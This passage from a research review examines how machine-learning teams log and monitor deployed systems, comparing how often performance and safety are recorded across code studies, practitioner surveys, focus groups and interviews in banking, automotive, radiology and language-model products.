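Even the few statements under deployment record little about how a system behaves with real users. The 2023 examples include messages about converting a model to a faster format and the time taken to process a batch of sentences. One records "precision", which here means the number format the model uses for arithmetic, not the performance metric. Chen and colleagues' figure of 0.7% for live monitoring amounts to about three statements out of 468. Their example is a message that Weights & Biases, an experiment-tracking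 tool, is starting up.

The two studies also classify developers' reasons for adding the logging statements, and neither has a category for harm. In the 2023 study, the reasons were mainly to track data and models, with some statements added to check the software and hardware set-up. Chen and colleagues' largest category is "monitoring", at 22.4%, by which they mostly mean monitoring training.

Chen and colleagues found that performance metrics such as accuracy and recall make up 6.9% of the reasons for logging, close to the 5.0% in the responsible-AI projects. Another 13.0% is for tracking training, including loss, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. If loss counts as a performance metric, the share for performance is between 6.9% and about 20%. Throughput and latency, which are service measures, make up only 1.1%, so these projects also rarely log response times,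 which makes sense for code whose main job is to train a model.

The 2023 study includes one kind of record that could help prevent harm. Some projects log missing values while they process data, and such a log would have revealed the hospital's empty medication fields the same night. A researcher looking only for safety metrics would overlook it.

Public code probably understates what companies log about live systems, for at least three reasons. Companies tend to keep their production code private, and much of the code on GitHub comes from research. Some monitoring happens outside the model's code, in dashboards, cloud settings and incident databases. Some tools also record measurements by default, so there is no logging statement to count. All three affect both performance and safety metrics, so it is hard to say whether they make the gap between the two look larger or smaller than it is.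 Incident databases are an exception, since they record harm but hardly ever accuracy.

The number of logging statements also differs from the number of log entries they produce. A statement in code that answers users may run a million times a day, while fifty statements in a training script may run once a month. Chen and colleagues' 0.7% is a share of logging statements, so live systems could account for a much higher share of log entries.

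### How dense and how usable the logs are

Machine-learning projects contain fewer logging statements per line of code than most other software. The 2023 study found one per 290 lines, compared with one per 51 in Java programs and one per 30 in C and C++ programs. Android apps had even fewer, with one per 479. Chen and colleagues found one per 194 lines in machine-learning projects, but they included only projects with some logging, whereas 22% of the projects in the 2023 study had none.

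The version published in 2024 was much larger, with 502 projects and 86,143 logging statements, and found only about one statement per 1,150 lines, according to a follow-up, *Empirical Characterization of Logging Smells in Machine Learning Code* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2026). The difference between 194 and 1,150 shows how much such figures depend on the choice of projects. Sparse logging could partly explain why safety metrics are absent, since a project that logs hardly anything will probably not log harm, but it cannot explain why performance metrics appear and safety metrics don't.

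In the 2026 follow-up, Foalem and colleagues examined the quality of the logging by looking for "smells", which in software engineering are signs of poor design that may not be actual bugs. They labelled 2,448 cases in 444 of the earlier projects, after excluding 58 that their owners had archived, and sorted them into 12 types, including logging without context, overwriting a metric, failing to log hyperparameters and logging sensitive data. Some of these would spoil performance and safety records alike. For example, an accuracy of 94% logged without a model version or date is not much use six months later. A metric counted as logged in a study may therefore come from a record too poor for anyone to reconstruct what happened.

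Unlike the other kinds of logging, logging sensitive data can reduce safety. The hospital would need each patient's age to notice that its model was failing people over 75, but a log of ages and diagnoses puts those patients at risk. Data protection and harm detection can conflict, which is a good reason not to group them both under safety.

### Coding agents and language-model applications

Software agents now write some of the code in these studies. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 pull requests (proposed code changes) by agents with 3,276 by people in 81 public repositories. Agents changed logging less often than people did in 58.4% of the repositories that could be compared. Where both added logging, agents added 30% more logging statements per thousand lines.

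Explicit instructions about logging were rare (4.7%), and agents failed to comply with requests for logging 67% of the time. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to logging, usually by fixing the code themselves without commenting to the agent. A team that wants its system to log every human override cannot rely on an agent to add this, even when asked.

Ouatiti and colleagues also cite earlier research on industrial safety-critical systems, where a failure can injure people. Logging in those systems was largely informal and depended on individual developers' expertise. If engineers log this way even where safety is the main concern, it is less surprising that machine-learning projects have no standard set of safety metrics in their code.

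They studied how agents write logging code for software of all kinds. They did not examine what chatbots and agents record about their own behaviour, and neither did the other code studies here. A researcher could search public chatbot projects for calls to filters that detect harmful text, then check whether each result is logged or only used to block the reply and then discarded. The 20 responsible-AI libraries include no such filter, so a chatbot project that logged every abusive reply would not have added to the 55 calls under security and safety.

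## Surveys: what practitioners say they record and value

Researchers can use questionnaires to ask about companies' live systems and about why a team left something out of its logs. Public code reveals little about either. But the results depend on who replies, how well they know what their systems record, and how the questions are worded.

### What respondents agree teams should log

Between 18 February and 5 April 2024, Foalem and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 2,735 addresses of contributors to the 85 open-source projects in their study, and 22 people replied (0.8%). Thirteen respondents (59.1%) were researchers, six were machine-learning engineers and three were data scientists.

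Each person saw a framework of suggested log entries in five categories, then a question about each category in the form "Do you agree that ...?".

| Category | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 14 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Fairness | 7 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 95.45% |
| Transparency and explainability | 5 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 86.36% |
| Privacy | 7 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 86.36% |
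| Reliability and safety | 5 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 81.82% |

"Reliability and safety" has the least support, but only four fewer people supported it than performance. If each of those four had been equally likely to prefer either category, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all four preferred the same one, so the difference could be chance. The strength of agreement is more informative, since at least nine of the 22 people strongly agreed about performance but not about safety.

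The bigger problem is that the "reliability and safety" question was only about logging the methods that protect sensitive data. The privacy question, whether audits should include logging that monitors and protects sensitive information, was nearly the same; 19 people agreed with it, compared with 18 for the reliability and safety question. The 81.82% therefore measures support for data-protection records. The survey had no question about logging injuries, abusive outputs or human overrides.

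Each question also asks respondents to agree with a claim that sounds responsible, and the reported results include no neutral option. This probably raises agreement in all five categories, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

### What the same people say they log

Foalem and colleagues then asked which of the framework's metrics people "consider, document, or log" when they implement a responsible-AI principle. Twenty chose accuracy and similar metrics, and 19 chose loss and hyperparameters. One chose encryption performance, and nobody chose individual fairness, which measures whether a model treats similar people alike.

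The question combines three different habits. Someone can "consider" an accuracy score by looking at it on the screen without recording it, so fewer than 20 people may log accuracy. The low counts are more reliable, because a person who doesn't consider a metric presumably doesn't log it.

On safety, 18 people approved of logging which methods protect the data, but only one tracks encryption performance, which in this framework means how long encryption takes. This difference doesn't show that 17 people fail to do what they believe in, because a team can log its protection methods without timing encryption. Most machine-learning projects never compute on encrypted data, so they have nothing to time. Fairness is a better test of the gap between values and practice, because both questions were about measuring it. Twenty-one people agreed that logging for fairness is vital, but few chose any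 fairness metric.

By contrast, when Foalem and colleagues asked which principles people implement most, security and safety came first with nine mentions, ahead of fairness (four), privacy (three) and transparency (two). In the projects' function calls, privacy came first, and security and safety came last. Foalem and colleagues take this as a gap between what practitioners value and what they implement. But the nine people who mentioned security and safety were describing what they do, and they may do it without either of the two encryption libraries in the study, for example by restricting who can use a system or fixing security holes.

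### Reasons people gave and reasons the researchers inferred

Foalem and colleagues name three obstacles to recording metrics that people approve of: limited awareness, technical barriers, and competing priorities that lead teams to prefer testing or external audits to logging. They say their survey highlighted these obstacles. Twelve people answered the relevant question, "Do your current logging practices support responsible AI principles?" The paper quotes six of them and sorts the answers into six themes.

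| Possible reason | Support in the answers |
|---|---|
| Limited awareness | Some. One theme is limited understanding, though no quotation illustrates it. Four of the 22 respondents did not know the concept of responsible AI, and ten knew it only somewhat. |
| Technical barriers | None of the quotations or themes mentions one. |
| Preference for testing or audits | No direct support. One person logs during training to evaluate models and compare them for class bias, which is a form of testing. |
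| Lack of commitment from management | One person answered "In no way, because the top-down commitment is missing." |
| Logs serve another purpose | Two people. One logs system events to fix performance problems and check for data leaks, and the other collects as much as possible about training. |

Technical barriers and a preference for testing are therefore explanations that Foalem and colleagues inferred. Both are plausible, and the survey answers are weak evidence against them, because respondents were asked whether their logging supports responsible AI, and anyone who gave a reason volunteered it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not fully explore the barriers.

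The answer about management is the clearest explanation any respondent gave, but it comes from one person. The last row of the table may matter more, because people who think of logs as a tool for finding bugs and reproducing experiments would routinely record accuracy and loss but might never consider recording harm. That would also fit the earlier finding that nearly three quarters of sampled logging statements contained no metrics.

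The themes rest on very little evidence. One respondent's remark, "Trying to work out if models I produce have any biases in them", appears under two of them, as a sign that people are aware of the principles but seldom apply them and as an example of someone who does use logging for fairness.

### Priorities compared with monitoring

A larger survey, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), asked 91 practitioners in 11 countries separate questions about what they monitor and what they consider important. It is a different work from the 2026 review of 94 sources. Of all respondents, 77% monitor machine-learning systems in production: 47% use automated tools, 19% monitor by hand, 9% rely on user feedback and 2% combine methods.

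Naveed and colleagues asked people which aspects of a system they prioritize when monitoring it. They used other answers to draw up eight categories of what people actually monitor. The eight highest priorities are listed below, each with the category that fits it best.

| Aspect | Share in the priorities question | Closest monitored category |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance | 12% | Model performance |
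| Response time | 11% | Response time |
| Safety | 9% | None |
| Fairness and bias | 8% | Fairness and bias |
| Privacy | 8% | Security and privacy |
| Security | 8% | Security and privacy |
| Resource usage and sustainability | 8% | Resource utilization |
| Availability | 6% | System reliability |

Of the other two monitored categories, one covers cost and the other covers data quality and drift. "System reliability" means service reliability, which includes uptime, error rates and crashes. Safety has no monitored category, although respondents chose it as a priority more often than availability, which does have one. Some respondents also chose regulatory compliance (6%) and transparency (5%), which have no obvious category either.

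Hazards may still be recorded under other categories. Security and privacy includes attacks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker slips into a model's input), and a dangerously wrong answer would lower a model's accuracy, if only slightly. Naveed and colleagues don't give the number of respondents for each category. They say only that people monitor fairness, privacy and cost far less often than performance, drift or response time. Their survey is therefore better evidence that safety monitoring lacks a recognised form than of how many teams go without it.

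The 12% for model performance in the priorities question is probably its share of all the aspects people ticked, if they could tick several, rather than the share of the 91 people who care about it. The figures for all the aspects add up to about 100%. The same paper's figures for experience with different techniques, such as supervised learning and generative AI, also add up to about 100%, although most practitioners have surely used more than one.

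The paper does not give the total number of ticks, but an extra aspect written in by one person appears as 1%. If that figure was rounded normally, there were at most about 200 ticks, or roughly two per person. At most about 24 people would then have chosen performance and 18 safety, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results also depend on the list of options, which contained more ethical and legal aspects than technical ones.

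### Problems people notice in live systems

What people monitor may depend on the problems they have already had. In the same survey, 70% of respondents had encountered problems in live systems, and Naveed and colleagues grouped their descriptions of these problems into seven themes.

| Theme | Share |
|---|---|
| Model performance | 38% |
| Response time | 25% |
| Infrastructure | 14% |
| Security and privacy violations | 11% |
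| Fairness violations | 8% |
| Consistency and reliability | 3% |
| Accessibility | 1% |

The two largest themes are also the top two priorities. Harm to people has no theme of its own, but it may still have occurred, since an injury may be less obvious than a slow response to the team that runs the system.

About three quarters of respondents who monitor had encountered problems, compared with a little under half of those who don't. The survey can't show whether monitoring uncovered the problems or the problems led people to start monitoring. But it does suggest that when a team doesn't monitor, having no known problems is weak evidence that there are none.

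Finding and fixing a problem usually takes one or two days for 44% of respondents, and three days or longer for about 40%. At the fictional triage hospital, where the pharmacy update caused nine extra missed cases a day, a three-day repair would leave 27 more urgent patients in the ordinary queue.

### Set-up work and false alarms

Naveed and colleagues asked people who monitor machine-learning systems what makes monitoring difficult, and about 31 answered. Operational overhead was the largest theme (40%), followed by set-up and configuration (31%), integration with existing systems (21%), and poor or missing data (8%).

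Set-up means choosing metrics, deciding on alert thresholds and connecting them to the right data. One respondent complained that a tool "required significant time to implement new monitoring requirements". False alarms are included in the overhead theme and have no separate percentage, though another respondent listed "noisy alerts" among the difficulties. Respondents also mentioned the cost of storage, computing power and labelling.

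These burdens apply to any metric, so they cannot alone explain why teams would neglect safety, but they could be greater for safety metrics. A team that already tracks response time has done that set-up, whereas a new measure of harm needs new definitions, new thresholds and probably new data. If harm is rare, most alarms from even a good detector are false. Naveed and colleagues suggest extra effort as one possible reason why few people monitor fairness and similar concerns, but this is their interpretation, since the survey had no question directly about it.

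Surprisingly few respondents complained about data, given how often labels are missing in live use. One did report trouble checking fairness across subgroups "due to the lack of balanced ground truth data". Perhaps most of the others track response times and input drift, which need no labels. The question also went only to people who monitor, so anyone who had given up monitoring for lack of labels would not have been asked.

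Respondents also said what they wanted from better tools. Automated set-up came first (19%), then better monitoring of model performance (18%), then fairness and bias (13%). Performance is already what people monitor most, and they still find it hard. Naveed and colleagues say they lack the data to tell whether the cause is immature tools, cost or low awareness.

### How much monitoring there was in 2022

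*Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) reports an earlier survey that asked practitioners how many of their production models they monitored at all. Between January and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, 188 people completed it. On average, they monitored fewer than 40% of these models. About a third monitored fewer than 20%, and about a fifth monitored at least 80%.

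The paper reports an average of 38.69%, with an interval from 38.50% to 38.83%. That is far too narrow to cover the sampling uncertainty. With 188 answers spread so widely, the average could be off by about four percentage points in either direction.

*ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (2024), a shorter paper on the same survey, reports that respondents mainly monitored inputs, outputs and decisions. In the longer paper, 63% of respondents monitored inputs and outputs and 62% monitored outputs and decisions, but only 28% monitored interpretability and 13% fairness. Safety was not one of the options. When the same respondents chose the most important requirements for their systems, model reliability ranked high, at 43%. System safety came near the bottom in this 2022 survey but third in the 2025 survey.

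The figures of under 40% and 77% do not show that monitoring doubled, because the first is a share of models and the second a share of people. If ten practitioners had equal numbers of models, and eight monitored half of theirs while two monitored none, 80% of practitioners would report monitoring but 60% of models would be unmonitored. The rise of safety in the rankings is equally uncertain, because the two questionnaires offered different lists and had different respondents.

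### Agents in production

The newest of these surveys, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), received 306 responses between July and October 2025 and based its main results on 86 agents that were in production or in a pilot. It also included interviews with 20 teams. The top development challenge was reliability, which the paper defines as consistent correct behaviour over time, so the term refers to output reliability.

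This seems to conflict with Naveed and colleagues' finding that consistency and reliability made up only 3% of problems in live systems. Much of the conflict comes from the two surveys labeling problems differently. Pan and colleagues would class an agent's wrong answers as a reliability problem, while Naveed and colleagues would class them under model performance, their largest theme. The systems also differ, because an agent takes many steps and so has more chances to fail than a model that returns one score.

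Response time also looks less important for agents. Of the deployed agents, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, and another 17% had no explicit limit. Many work in the background on jobs that would take a person far longer. Respondents to the 91-person survey may therefore have prioritized response time because of the kinds of systems they ran.

Human review is the most common way to check an agent, and 74% of the deployed agents depend mainly on it. Three quarters of teams use expert feedback or A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users, instead of formal benchmarks. Human review could supply much of the missing safety data. The team learns from each correction what the agent got wrong and what the error might have caused, but the correction helps with monitoring only if somebody logs it.

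Pan and colleagues also asked why people build agents. Of 66 respondents, 80% named productivity and 12% (about eight people) named reducing risk. Pan and colleagues connect this difference to measurement, since a team can show higher productivity by timing a task with and without the agent, while a reduction in risk takes a long time to demonstrate. The explanation is reasonable, but the question was about motives, and a company that builds an agent to save time might still monitor it closely for harm.

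### Who answered and who did not

| Survey | How people were reached | Answers | Closest it came to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foalem and colleagues | Emails to 2,735 open-source contributors | 22 | Methods of protecting sensitive data |
| *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* | A convenience sample | 188 | System safety as a requirement |
| Naveed and colleagues | LinkedIn, X and a paid survey panel | 91 | "Safety" as a monitoring priority |
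| Pan and colleagues | Events, an online course and professional networks | 306, of which 86 on deployed agents | Reducing risk as a reason to build |

None of these surveys randomly sampled teams with live systems. Foalem and colleagues wrote to people whose projects use responsible-AI libraries, and those who replied were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. If supporters of logging data protection were three times as likely to reply as opponents, the 18 out of 22 respondents in favor would correspond to 60% support among everyone contacted.

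Naveed and colleagues recruited 63 people through social media and direct messages, and 28 through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. They added questions to weed out inattentive or inexperienced participants, and excluded two. They looked for experience with machine learning in general, but people who monitor their systems may have been keener to take part, in which case 77% is too high. Most respondents lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States (78% in the paper's country breakdown, 85% in its discussion of limitations). Two thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, and large hospitals and banks may work differently.

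The survey of agents is subject to survivorship bias. Pan and colleagues kept only systems in production or in a pilot, which left out teams that had abandoned an agent because it was unreliable or dangerous. They recommend treating their results as qualitative evidence rather than "fixed prevalence estimates".

Respondents also skip questions. In Foalem and colleagues' survey, 12 of 22 respondents answered the question about current logging. About a third of Naveed and colleagues' 91 respondents described their difficulties, and 53 of the 86 respondents with deployed agents answered the question about response times. Open questions take effort to answer, so the answers may come mostly from people with strong opinions or bad experiences.

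Recruiting through personal contacts gets more replies but reaches a narrower range of people. For *Advancing Software Monitoring*, Hrusto, Runeson and colleagues (2024) sent 30 contacts a questionnaire about monitoring ordinary software and asked them to pass it on. They received 25 responses from 11 Swedish companies. Many of the contacts came from the customer network of a quality-assurance firm that employed two of the researchers, so these companies probably care more about software quality than most.

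In the survey by Hrusto and colleagues, people in different roles at the same company often disagreed about how frequently its systems failed, which is a reason to doubt any single person's account of what a company does. Hrusto and colleagues dealt with this by using the highest frequency that anyone reported. In the anonymous survey of 91 practitioners, the researchers could not have detected such disagreements, because they did not know who worked where.

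## Interviews and focus groups: how teams choose what to monitor

In interviews and focus groups, researchers can ask what went wrong last time, who noticed and what they looked at next. In a survey, a respondent can tick "safety" as a priority without explaining how they would notice a failure. Interviews and focus groups cover few teams, so they are more useful for learning why a team records something than for estimating how many teams do.

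The fullest list of what teams capture comes from Leest and colleagues, whose focus groups supplied some of the faults described earlier. They held seven sessions with 37 participants at six organisations. Three sessions were in banking, two in e-commerce, one in financial technology and one in industrial technology. The participants were 17 data scientists, 15 machine-learning engineers, three platform engineers and two people from the business side. Leest and colleagues rated monitoring as advanced in only one session and as "early" in four, which meant mostly manual work and basic tracking that the team rarely acted on.

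### How the researchers asked about incidents

Each session lasted about an hour and used a printed poster that divided a machine-learning system and its surroundings into six parts, including data processing, the model and the application that turns predictions into actions. Participants first said what they found difficult about monitoring, then placed their system on the poster. Next they described specific incidents while the facilitators wrote on sticky notes. At the end, everyone checked the notes.

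The facilitators kept their questions neutral, for example "how did the incident surface?", and did not tell participants what kinds of information a team might capture. This avoided suggesting answers, but it also meant that the facilitators never asked about injuries, complaints or overrides.

Leest and colleagues then assigned each piece of captured information in the transcripts to a part of the system and a type, using categories from an earlier literature review. They separately coded information that people used or needed but did not systematically capture. For example, if the team at the fictional triage hospital had said "we chart the share of patients flagged as urgent", that would count as a captured prediction metric, while "the head nurse rings us when something looks odd" would count as uncaptured.

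When statements kept coming up that fitted none of the categories, they added a new one. Business outcomes entered the scheme this way.

### What the teams captured

| Sessions (of 7) | Information that teams systematically captured |
|---|---|
| 6 | Prediction metrics, such as the share of positive predictions |
| 5 | Metrics on the inputs that reach the model, such as the share of empty values |
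| 4 | Metrics on executed actions, such as the intervention rate |
| 4 | Outcome metrics, such as the share of visitors who buy something |
| 3 | Latency, throughput and similar serving measures |
| 3 | Customer segments, such as country or device type |
| 3 | Quality metrics on stored input tables (the paper counts three sessions but lists four) |
| 2 | Source-table structure; source-table metrics; run times of data jobs; code and settings of data jobs; maps of data dependencies; plausible ranges for inputs; plausible ranges for the predicted quantity |
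| 1 | Customer groups defined by behaviour; freshness of input tables; model documentation; versions of decision rules |

None of the 18 entries measures harm. The closest is outcome metrics, which in these sessions meant measures such as customer satisfaction, sales and prevented losses. Prevented losses are measured in money, though one may well also be an avoided harm if a customer would otherwise have lost their savings to fraud.

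Participants in only three sessions described tracking accuracy in live use, which they did when they had feedback to calculate it from. Most of the six teams with prediction metrics watched how the distribution of predictions changed over time, which needs no labels. The code studies found accuracy mostly in training code, where labels are available, so the apparent gap between how often performance and safety are recorded may narrow once a system goes live and both become hard to measure.

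The teams monitor for the kinds of faults they have already had. Data problems were the main kind of failure in six of the seven sessions. Teams in six sessions counted empty fields somewhere in their data, but the triage hospital did not. One participant wanted "to make sure technical metrics catch things before the business metrics".

### What the missing safety entry proves

The poster had a space for anything that did not fit its categories, and the researchers added a category for outcomes because people kept mentioning them. They would probably have added one for harm too if several teams had relied on harm records during their incidents, so its absence is some evidence that few did.

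But it seems unlikely that four of the seven teams, two of them at a large bank, had no record of how fast their models responded. More likely, response times did not come up because nobody's incident depended on them or because another team handles them. The same could be true of complaints and harm. Customer-service and compliance staff would be more likely to know about those, and Leest and colleagues list no one in either role.

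Asking about incidents also favours faults that somebody noticed. If a fraud filter wrongly blocked a customer's rent payment and the bank did not record the consequences, the team would have no incident to describe. The participants' sectors also matter, since a bad product recommendation rarely injures anyone.

Finally, seven sessions are a small sample. Even if the teams had been chosen at random, finding no harm metrics in any session would be compatible with up to about 35% of all teams having them (1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35).

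### Outcomes that teams cannot observe

Three teams described the problem of hidden outcomes, as with the bank's refused loans. The financial-technology team and one e-commerce team had the model score a small share of cases on which the system took no action. The industrial-technology team asked affected customers whether the intervention had been appropriate.

That industrial team and one of the banking teams could not use control groups because of regulation or business risk. A participant from the industrial team said that missed cases are costly and that people consider false alarms less serious. A control group is harder to justify when a missed case would do more harm.

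Other obstacles were practical. One banking team wanted to collect customer feedback, but the product had nowhere for customers to give it. Two teams said feedback arrived too late to be useful. One participant complained that it was hard to attribute a change in a business figure to a change in the model, because so much else changes in between. None of the three banking sessions captured outcomes as a metric. Banks know which customers have stopped repaying, but another department presumably holds that information.

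### Faults between teams and false alarms

In four sessions, participants said that gaps in coverage made their alerts hard to act on. The gaps were worst where one team passed data to another. When a model's predictions shift, the team cannot tell a fault from an ordinary change in customers unless someone has measured the upstream data. Teams that find a problem in an upstream table also need to know its effect on decisions to judge whether it matters. At the triage hospital, the pharmacy staff knew about the software update and the model's team could see that urgent flags had dropped, but no one had both facts.

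Data engineers usually check the tables, while machine-learning engineers monitor the model. One team took a few months to notice that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data. Another spent what a participant called "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in a data source. That team recorded configuration versions but had not connected them to the monitoring charts.

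Decision rules add to the confusion because a harmful decision may come from a rule rather than the model. A participant in a banking session estimated that the bank had about a hundred times as many rules as models, and the financial-technology team described "rules before us, rules afterwards, rules between us". A safety metric calculated from the model's outputs would not detect a bad rule applied after the model, but one calculated from executed actions could.

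Two teams said that extensive monitoring produced many false alarms. The financial-technology team dealt with this by combining signals. For example, it treated an increase in an input's empty values as important only if the predictions also shifted.

In their 2025 survey paper, Naveed and colleagues summarise several earlier interview studies that found difficulties similar to those raised in the seven sessions. Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers, whose main difficulties included investigating data-quality alerts and debugging rare errors. The 13 practitioners in a study by Shergadwala and colleagues complained of unreliable drift detection and had privacy concerns about outside monitoring tools. Lewis and colleagues interviewed 20 people and found that the most prominent mismatch in live systems was a lack of runtime metrics, logs and user feedback.

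### Correctness that only colleagues can judge

In five sessions, participants relied on colleagues to recognise wrong answers. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said, and another team learned of problems through "an angry phone call". Analysts and product staff know what the outputs should look like, but much of that knowledge never becomes an automated check.

Two teams had turned some of it into rules. One knew that about 5% of its predictions should be positive, so a jump to 20% would mean something was wrong with the population or the model. Rules like this take little effort and need no labels, but they catch only errors large enough to change the overall share of positive predictions.

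Unlike metrics, phone calls let people report harms that no one thought to define. But the team gets these reports only if the affected person knows whom to call. An analyst who sees an odd chart can call the team, while a refused loan applicant usually doesn't know that a model was involved. And unless someone records the calls, the team can't count them or notice that they are becoming more frequent.

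Colleagues may also disagree about what "correct" means. Data scientists in these sessions tended to accept a model whose predictions matched the true rate in the population, while business staff wanted the system to trigger a steady number of actions. A model could meet both criteria and still make most of its mistakes on the same few people.

### Cars and telecoms networks

One would expect teams that build safety-critical systems to have better metrics for harm. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people. Two were academics who had worked in industry, and the others came from five companies, including a carmaker, a developer of automated driving and a telecoms firm. The interviewees included a functional safety manager and a requirements engineer, roles missing from Leest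 and colleagues' list. Heyn and colleagues call software critical if its failure could injure or kill someone, violate privacy or rights, or do serious economic or environmental damage. They limit their conclusions to safety-critical systems.

A runtime monitor in a car is software that runs beside the model and can check its output before the car acts on it, unlike a dashboard that someone reads the next morning. The monitor has to fit on a small computer and must not delay the car's response.

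Even so, five of the interviewees had trouble defining metrics for such a monitor. The safety manager said that everyone considers confidence important, then asked, "But what can actually go wrong here?" Heyn and colleagues argue that a confidence score is of little use until engineers know how it relates to actual performance, which is a problem of calibration. Four interviewees could see only the model's inputs and outputs. One said this was because a supplier did not want to reveal the details.

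Safety standards gave teams limited help. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for road-vehicle electronics, gives acceptable fault rates per hour for hardware. One engineer pointed out that it gives no such rate for software and focuses on the development process instead, so teams cannot look up how many wrong classifications per hour are acceptable. Interviewees said that companies often apply the safety requirements to a conventional monitor rather than to the model, so that safety has "moved from the model to the monitor". One interviewee objected that safety should depend on both.

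Such a monitor can make performance worse. Suppose a model correctly recognises 950 out of 1,000 occasions when it is safe to overtake, and the monitor wrongly blocks 2% of those 950. The car then overtakes on 931 occasions, and the recorded true-positive rate drops from 95% to 93.1%. The monitor may well be worth having if it also blocks some dangerous manoeuvres. One interviewee described the same trade-off of better safety for a lower true-positive rate. A team that logs only performance would see the drop but not the improvement in safety.

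In these interviews, safety engineers ask about failure modes and fault rates, which hardly feature in the focus groups at banks and shops. It is less clear whether the two groups log different things. Heyn and colleagues asked what makes monitors difficult to specify and whether safety standards help, so their interviewees were bound to talk about safety. Leest and colleagues asked about incidents in general and listed what teams capture. In these studies, no one asked both groups the same neutral questions.

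### Hospitals and clinics

Medicine also has a long tradition of recording harm, and medical staff often review a model's answer before acting on it. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports interviews with ten radiologists in Europe and six in the United States, conducted between April and June 2024. Most of the radiologists' AI projects had not yet reached full clinical use.

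The most common method was to compare the AI's past answers with the radiologists' written reports. This measures accuracy using the report as the label, but the report is only a proxy for the correct answer. Radiologists miss things too, and they may be more inclined to agree with the AI if they have already seen its answer. Some departments also had users note cases where they disagreed with the AI, so that a committee or the vendor could discuss them. Automated methods were much less common.

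Chow and colleagues list patient outcomes among the metrics that radiologists in the interviews thought someone should monitor, but none of the five current practices they identified tracks what happened to the patient. So in this sample, too, people recorded performance rather than outcomes.

Radiology departments face different obstacles from the banks. They have a written report for each scan fairly soon, so getting labels is less of a problem than finding time to compare them with the AI's output. Radiologists said that recording every AI error added to their workload and that it was hard to get colleagues to do it consistently. Incomplete demographic data limited checks for bias, and some vendors had no useful way to monitor their own products.

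Chow carried out all the interviews while working for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of the 16 participants. All 16 were chosen for their interest or experience in AI, so ordinary departments may monitor less than theirs do. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

Clinical teams' own accounts also suggest that monitoring is still new. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, report that the Mayo Clinic's radiology team has released 17 algorithms into clinical use since 2019 but only recently put more emphasis on monitoring them. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study in radiology, describes common practice as informal feedback from users, retrospective audits and adverse event reports. Adverse event reports record actual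 harm, but they can help to monitor a model only if whoever files the report realises that the model played a part.

### Language-model products

Some of the newest clinical systems use language models, and their teams have made very different choices about what to measure. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an earlier trial of an AI scribe, which drafts notes from a doctor's conversation with a patient. Across 20 clinicians and 8,527 consultations, the researchers measured documentation time and clinician burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. Burnout is a harm to the doctor, but a note that left out a patient's allergy would not have affected either measure unless someone had to correct it.

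Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Kenya, came much closer to a safety metric. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes its language-model tool, which checks clinicians' decisions and responds with green, yellow or red. Clinical leaders could see the inputs, responses and final patient records for more than 8,000 model calls a day. They reviewed red alerts and found them generally of high quality, but were concerned that clinicians often did not act on them. Their main indicator was the "left in red" rate, which tracks visits that end with a red warning unresolved.

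This rate measures conditions that can lead to harm, and Penda could calculate it without waiting to learn whether the patient got worse. It doesn't count dangerous decisions that the tool wrongly marked green, and it would also improve if the tool gave fewer red warnings.

A simple explanation for the difference is that clinicians were already looking at the tool's answers, so their agreement or disagreement was available to record, whereas nobody at an online shop reviews each recommendation. A bank whose staff check every blocked payment could record overrides just as easily, even without a tradition of safety engineering. It may also matter that clinical leaders, who are responsible for patients, chose this indicator, while data scientists and engineers made up most of the focus groups at the banks and shops.

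There is less detail about what language-model teams outside medicine record. Some respondents to Naveed and colleagues' survey said they monitored generative AI by hand because they could not find suitable automated tools. One said that what counts as a good answer varies too much between subject areas for generic monitors to be feasible.

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies, and also reviewed 87 papers. Their report, which focuses especially on generative AI, describes six kinds of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. It has no separate category for safety. If a chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice, one team might record it as a functionality problem and another as a human-factors problem, and neither count would include all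 such cases. Practitioners at the workshops repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring incidents, and Rao and colleagues list the lack of information sharing about incidents among the main obstacles.

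## Literature and tools: what monitoring products offer

Few teams in the surveys and interviews described a safety metric, but many software products are advertised as providing one. In Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review of 94 sources, the four properties that sources cover most often are safety, operational performance (speed, errors and cost), feature drift (a change in the inputs) and prediction drift (a change in the outputs). Accuracy and other measures of predictive performance rank below all four.

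That ranking shows what people write about, and many of the writers sell monitoring software. It doesn't measure what teams record, so it can differ from most of the evidence from code, surveys and interviews without contradicting it.

### Where the safety coverage comes from

Naveed and colleagues searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 results from Google. They kept 60 of 7,186 results and found another 34 sources by following citations. They included only sources about systems in live use, which ruled out methods tested only on benchmarks. Of the 94 sources, 37 are academic, and the other 57 include 39 tool websites. A vendor's feature list and a set of interviews with engineers each count as one source.

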